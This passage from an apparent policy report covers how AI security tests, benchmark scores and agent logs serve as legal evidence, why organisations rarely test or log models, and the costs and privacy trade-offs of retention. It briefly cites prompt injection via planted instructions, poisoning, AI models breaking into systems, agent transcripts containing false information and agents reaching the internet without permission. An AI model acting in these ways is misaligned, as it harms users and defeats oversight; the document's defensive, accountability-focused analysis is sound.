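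A developer could object that the Minimal Standard lacks the public consultation and legal authority behind a regulation. It is also too narrow to help in a case about a drone or a financial assistant, and a company that passed might still have neglected the adaptive testing a careful developer would do.

A more basic difficulty is that an attack success rate measures only part of what a court needs to know. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

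B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a company's model faces 50 serious attacks a year. A benchmark indicates that 40% would succeed now and 10% would succeed with a new filter. One successful attack in 100 causes a loss of $5 million. The filter would then be expected to prevent this much harm each year:

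50 × (0.40 − 0.10) × 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $750,000

If the filter costs $300,000 a year, a company that doesn't install it looks negligent. But suppose the benchmark's automated judge labeled many harmless responses as harmful, and only a tenth of the reported successes were real. The success rates fall to 4% and 1%, the prevented harm falls to $75,000, and the company's decision looks reasonable. The benchmark also doesn't show how many attacks to expect or how often a successful attack leads to harm.

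Errors by the benchmark's judge could keep a score out of court. Before US federal judges admit expert evidence, they weigh whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, what its known error rate is and whether the field accepts it. A method doesn't have to satisfy every factor. Maple and colleagues published error rates for the MLCommons benchmark, which helps, but those rates can't be correct for the benchmark's own results. An opposing lawyer would also object that the attack prompts are secret, though a court could let both sides' experts examine them under a confidentiality order.

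The threat model also has to match the case. The MLCommons benchmark doesn't test agents, so a good score would be weak evidence that a company had protected an agent against prompt injection. The court would also need proof that the tested model was the version in use, with the same filters and settings. An injured person can prove this more easily if the company kept the model's hash and configuration with its logs.

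Lawmakers could give tests more legal weight than courts would give them on their own. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have protected developers in some injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Such a rule would make the outcome of a case easier to predict and reward developers for submitting to outside review. It would also make a bad test more harmful, because an injured person might lose the case if the certifier had used only static attacks. The law would be safer if it treated certification as evidence and let the injured person rebut it with the results of an adaptive attack.

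### Getting logs into evidence

Courts already have rules for digital records, so logs are easier to use as evidence than benchmark scores. In US federal courts, a qualified person can certify that a copy of electronic data is genuine by comparing its hash with the original's. The party offering the copy then usually doesn't need a witness to authenticate it at trial. The certification proves only that the copy is accurate, so the other side can still argue that the original contains false information, as some of the transcripts from OpenAI's agents did.

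American courts are more lenient than the EU directive towards a company that loses its records. The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company then carelessly loses electronic records and can't replace them, a federal judge can take steps to limit the harm to the other side. But the judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to assume they were unfavourable. The EU directive doesn't require a claimant to prove such intent when a company fails to disclose evidence it has.

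## Why have organisations been slow to adopt these practices?

In interviews and surveys since 2020, many people who build machine-learning systems said they knew little about attacks on models and that protecting the models was nobody's job. Lack of time and money also held them back. A company may also keep few records because of privacy law or because the records could be used as evidence against it, though practitioners have said much less about these reasons.

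### What practitioners said

The first detailed evidence came from Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Most worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking and cybersecurity. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security.

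Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of all 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the attack that RobustBench tests models against.

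The security staff mostly couldn't detect an attack on a model or respond to one. The Microsoft team listed what they lacked compared with ordinary software security. Models didn't send events to the monitoring tools that analysts already used. Responders had no good way to work out how far an attack had spread, or to isolate one model from the systems that depended on it. Nobody had settled whether an investigator should collect the model file, the queries, the training data or all three. This list is the team's own analysis, not a count of answers, and researchers have since filled some of the gaps.

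Many analysts also assumed that popular software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks. Some customers of hosted models expected the provider to deal with the problem.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described a clear attack on machine learning, three involving evasion and two involving poisoning. Even among these, two of the evasion cases were doubtful because they involved self-driving vehicles that may simply have made mistakes. In one poisoning case, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

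Organisations had more safeguards, such as incident-response plans, if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected an attack, or had used AI for longer. Their size made no clear difference. The link with past circumventions suggests a circular problem, because a company that doesn't monitor its models will rarely discover an attack, and so has little reason to start monitoring.

To learn why adoption has been slow, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on the freelancing site Upwork without any mention of security. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. One had put a defence in place, one had tested models for weaknesses to attack, and none monitored models for attacks.

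The interviewees' security training at work covered matters such as passwords and phishing. One data scientist said of attacks on models, "In the companies that I work, nobody cares about this." Some who knew about the attacks misunderstood them. One interviewee's company offered its models through a public interface, but he believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to fool the models. Data teams, model builders and security staff often worked separately, and each could assume that another group had dealt with the risk.

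Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found similar confusion in 15 interviews at European start-ups. A participant might move from evasion to cryptographic keys in one sentence. Of the 14 who answered a question about their company's goals for AI, 13 listed performance and six listed security.

The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five had found security weaknesses in machine-learning projects. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference.

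The team also gave 15 students two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. Despite its title, the study can't show whether industry or academia is better prepared, because the two groups answered different questions.

None of these samples represents industry as a whole. Grosse and colleagues recruited some respondents from online groups, including one for users of an attack library, and several people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little. Their survey may therefore overstate how much practitioners know. Mink and colleagues reduced that bias by not mentioning security in their recruitment advertisement, and found even less protection.

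### How many organisations log and test now

Surveys from 2026 show that these practices are still uncommon. The table combines figures from *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (August 2026), by the security research firm IANS, and *The AI Security Gap* (2026), by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals.

| Practice | Share of organisations | Source |
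|---|---|---|
| Log and monitor prompts | 31% | IANS |
| Detect and defend against prompt injection | 19% | IANS |
| Attack their own AI systems as a test | 16% | IANS |
| Filter or restrict a model's outputs | 15% | IANS |
| Have a documented, regularly tested way to shut AI down | 12% | ISACA |

IANS reports that about 71% of organisations have never run an adversarial test. In an ISACA poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026).

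Figures for AI agents are scarcer. The market research company IDC (2026) reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents, that 35% couldn't shut down a rogue one, and that there is often no record of what an agent did. None of these surveys measures how many firms save an agent's full context and the exact arguments of its tool calls. A company can log prompts without saving either, so the share that could reconstruct an agent's action is probably well below 31%.

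Estimates of how many organisations test their AI systems vary with who is surveyed. Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports on a 2025 survey of more than 4,400 people by Applause, a company that sells software testing. The survey found that about a third of organisations used rigorous methods such as attacking their own systems. That is twice the IANS figure, but Applause surveyed developers and testers, who may have answered about the products they build rather than every AI tool their employer uses.

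Several of these organisations sell products or services to close the gap they describe, so the exact percentages are best treated with caution. The questions also differed from those asked in 2020, when three of 25 organisations said they secured their models, so the figures can't be compared directly.

### Making it somebody's job

Lack of expertise is still a common complaint. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), half of the respondents named it as a main barrier to securing AI, and 75% relied on existing security controls. This appears to be the survey of 300 American security leaders that The Hacker News (2026) reported in March. Pentera sells security testing, but its finding matches what practitioners told academic researchers.

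More training would help, but building safeguards into existing tools may be a quicker remedy. Many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed said they would use defences that came with the libraries and cloud services they already had, but they knew of none, and they found research papers hard to turn into working software. Similarly, if the software that runs an agent saved a full trace by default, a company wouldn't need a forensic specialist to have evidence after an incident.

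Clients' demands also changed what practitioners did. One interviewee took security courses only because large clients required proof of training. But clients rarely asked about attacks on models, because most had never heard of them. A hospital or bank could change this by asking its suppliers for the results of an adaptive test and a sample trace. A supplier would then need to assign someone to produce them.

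Conventional software security improved partly because a company suffered an expensive attack. In 2001, the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while engineers and security experts fixed known flaws together. It then made security checks part of every stage of development. The Microsoft team reports 45% fewer known vulnerabilities in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in SQL Server 2000. Microsoft was reporting on its own work, and other changes may have contributed. By 2020, 122 organisations had adopted some form of the process.

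### What it costs

Storing text is cheap. Suppose a company handles one million AI sessions a day and each leaves 200 kilobytes of records:

1,000,000 × 200 KB = 200 GB a day

200 GB × 183 days ≈ 37 TB over six months

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period of six months for keeping logs. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 37 terabytes of logs costs about $730 a month. Backup copies and a search index would add to the bill, but it would still be small for a company with a million sessions a day.

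Reading the records costs far more than storing them. At about four characters per token, a 200-kilobyte session is 50,000 tokens, so the company's one million daily sessions produce 50 billion tokens. If a model costs $1 per million tokens, reading everything once costs $50,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a month, roughly 2,000 times the cost of storage. Human review adds to this. If the model flags one session in 1,000 and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, reviewing the day's 1,000 flagged sessions takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

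Agents can produce much larger records. An agent usually resends its whole context to the model at each step, so a simple logging program saves the same text many times. If the context grows evenly to 200 kilobytes over 20 steps, the saved copies total 2.1 megabytes, more than ten times the size of the final context. Software can avoid this by storing each passage once and recording which passages the model received at each step.

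The best answer to the cost objection is to save nearly everything and read selectively. The company might have a model check every payment and a random 1% of other sessions. At the same price, the 1% sample costs $500 a day. If something goes wrong, investigators can read the rest of the relevant records. That can be expensive too. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $300 of computing credit per transcript, though it went well beyond a single reading.

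By reading selectively, the company may miss an attack in progress. It should therefore choose what to check based on how much damage an action could do, as well as how suspicious the text looks.

Testing and defence cost more than storage. A defence contractor interviewed by Mink and colleagues said that proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Small firms can't afford that, but they can run published static tests cheaply. Firms that use the same model can also share the cost of testing it, though each firm would still have to test its own documents, tools and permissions.

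Some defences also make a system perform worse. About two-thirds of the professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' survey expected security measures to affect accuracy. An analyst who built financial models told Mink and colleagues that a bank would not accept lower accuracy, because it would lose money. The worry is reasonable, since one filter against prompt injection nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed. Companies can avoid some of this loss by limiting what the agent may do without approval, though approvals take employees' time.

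### Privacy against retention

Records that help investigate failures often contain what people typed, uploaded or said. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data. These rules have exceptions, including for data that another law requires a company to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. A company can therefore keep such records, but it has to justify what it keeps and for how long.

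A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who used OpenAI's API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements required OpenAI to keep none of their data.

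OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and the court approved their agreement in October 2025. Under the agreement, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats had ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

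The order protected possible evidence, but it also affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers whose chats it never stored, which showed businesses that the surest way to protect privacy was to have no records. Without records, however, an investigator would have nothing to examine.

Tiered retention is a reasonable compromise. A company keeps full records for a short time, and smaller or more selective records for longer. With the same million sessions a day, it might choose these periods:

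| Record | Kept for | Amount stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every session | 30 days | 6 TB |
| Full text of the 1% with the most serious actions, such as payments | 2 years | 1.5 TB |
| A 1 KB entry for each session, with the time, model version, type of action and a hash of the full record | 10 years | 3.7 TB |

The total is about 11 terabytes, less than a third of what six months of full records would take. Most private conversations are deleted after a month. Even the short entries may count as personal data if they can be linked to someone, so the company would have to justify keeping them for ten years. It would also have to suspend deletion of relevant records when it expected a lawsuit.

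The main weakness of this scheme is that people often discover failures late. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models at least three months after the earliest one. By then, a 30-day limit would have removed any records outside the serious 1%. An attack can also begin in a session that looks harmless. If an agent reads a planted instruction in March, copies it into its notes and makes a payment in June, the company would have a record of the payment but not of the session that explains it. Keeping every session in which an agent changes its notes, settings or scheduled jobs would partly solve this problem. High-risk systems would also have to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

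Rules about who can access records matter as much as how long the records are kept. A company can encrypt the full text of conversations and require two people, one of them outside the product team, to approve each use of the key. It can also log every time someone opens a conversation. These measures protect users from curious employees, but a court can still order the company to decrypt the records.

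### Records of people who evade surveillance

Some people attack AI systems for good reasons. As Albert and colleagues point out, a facial-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A photographer may alter pictures of a demonstration so that software can't pick out the faces. Someone else may probe a model to find out whether its maker trained it on their photograph, which could help them bring a lawsuit.

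An operator that logged every suspected evasion, with an image, a time and a place, could create a list of protesters for the police. Albert and colleagues, who don't make this argument, proposed mandatory logging to restrain a system's owners. But the abuser may be a government that runs the system and would therefore control the log.

A safer log would record what the operator did, such as who ran each search and on what authority, and keep only a count of suspected evasions. The AI Act's minimum for remote biometric identification is close to this, since a person who evades recognition produces no match and need not appear in the log. Investigators would then have no image from which to learn how an attack worked. That loss may be too great for a camera at a bank vault, and the bank could reasonably keep images for a few days. For police cameras at a demonstration, the danger to the people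 in the pictures is a stronger reason to keep none.

Albert and colleagues also want vendors to refuse to strengthen a system against attack when doing so would endanger human rights, for example when an authoritarian government wants to identify protesters. Based on experience with commercial spyware, they accept that such voluntary commitments do little to stop determined abusers.

### Who pays and who benefits

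Good records may help an injured customer sue the company that kept them, and a company that finds a weakness by testing its own model can't later claim that it didn't know. Some of the benefits of record-keeping and testing also go to others, including users who avoid harm, competitors who learn from the company's failures, and investigators of later incidents.

Suppose that testing and logging cost a company C a year and prevent harm worth H, of which the company would have had to pay a share s. Let R be the extra legal cost that the records are likely to create. The company gains from the work only if:

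s × H > C + R

If the work costs $400,000 and prevents $2 million of harm, society gains $1.6 million a year. But a company that would have paid for only 10% of the harm saves $200,000 and loses money overall. If it would have paid for 30%, it saves $600,000, and the work is worthwhile for the company unless R is more than $200,000. R can also be negative, because records sometimes clear a company of blame.

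There is little direct evidence of how much R influences companies. The engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed talked about time, money and responsibility, but lawyers or executives might have answered differently. Two multinational companies declined to take part in Bieringer and colleagues' study after internal risk assessments. Their refusal shows caution about discussing security with outsiders, but they may have been protecting trade secrets rather than avoiding liability.

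Lawmakers can increase s by making companies pay for more of the harm, but this may also increase R. The EU's new liability rules solve only part of the problem, because they are stricter with a company that hides its records than with one that kept none. Requiring companies to keep basic logs would remove the advantage of having none.

Protected reporting lowers R. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could collect near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission but doing no damage.

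Such a scheme should protect the report but not the logs behind it, or companies could use it to hide evidence from people they had injured. It may also attract fewer reports than the aviation scheme, because pilots can lose their licences and so benefit from a waived penalty, while most AI developers face no comparable penalty for a near miss.

Insurers could reward good practice by charging less to companies that keep traces outside the agent's control and test their systems every year, or by covering only those companies. To set a fair price, however, insurers need to know how often attacks succeed and what they cost. Grosse and colleagues found only five clear attacks among 139 respondents, which is far too few to estimate either. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one new jailbreak could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers may respond by limiting cover for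 AI, and companies without cover would get no discount for keeping records.

Contracts are the most practical remedy when a provider holds evidence that its customer needs. Before it builds a product on someone else's model, a company could ask the provider to:

- name the exact model version in every response, and sign that statement
- give notice before it changes or retires a model
- keep retired models for an agreed period
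- preserve relevant records as soon as the customer reports an incident, and hand them over within a fixed number of days

These terms would require some of the provider's storage and staff time, and would expose it to more claims. A start-up has little power to insist on them, though a government department or a large bank has more. Once a provider has built the system needed to meet these terms for one important customer, it can offer them to smaller customers at little extra cost.
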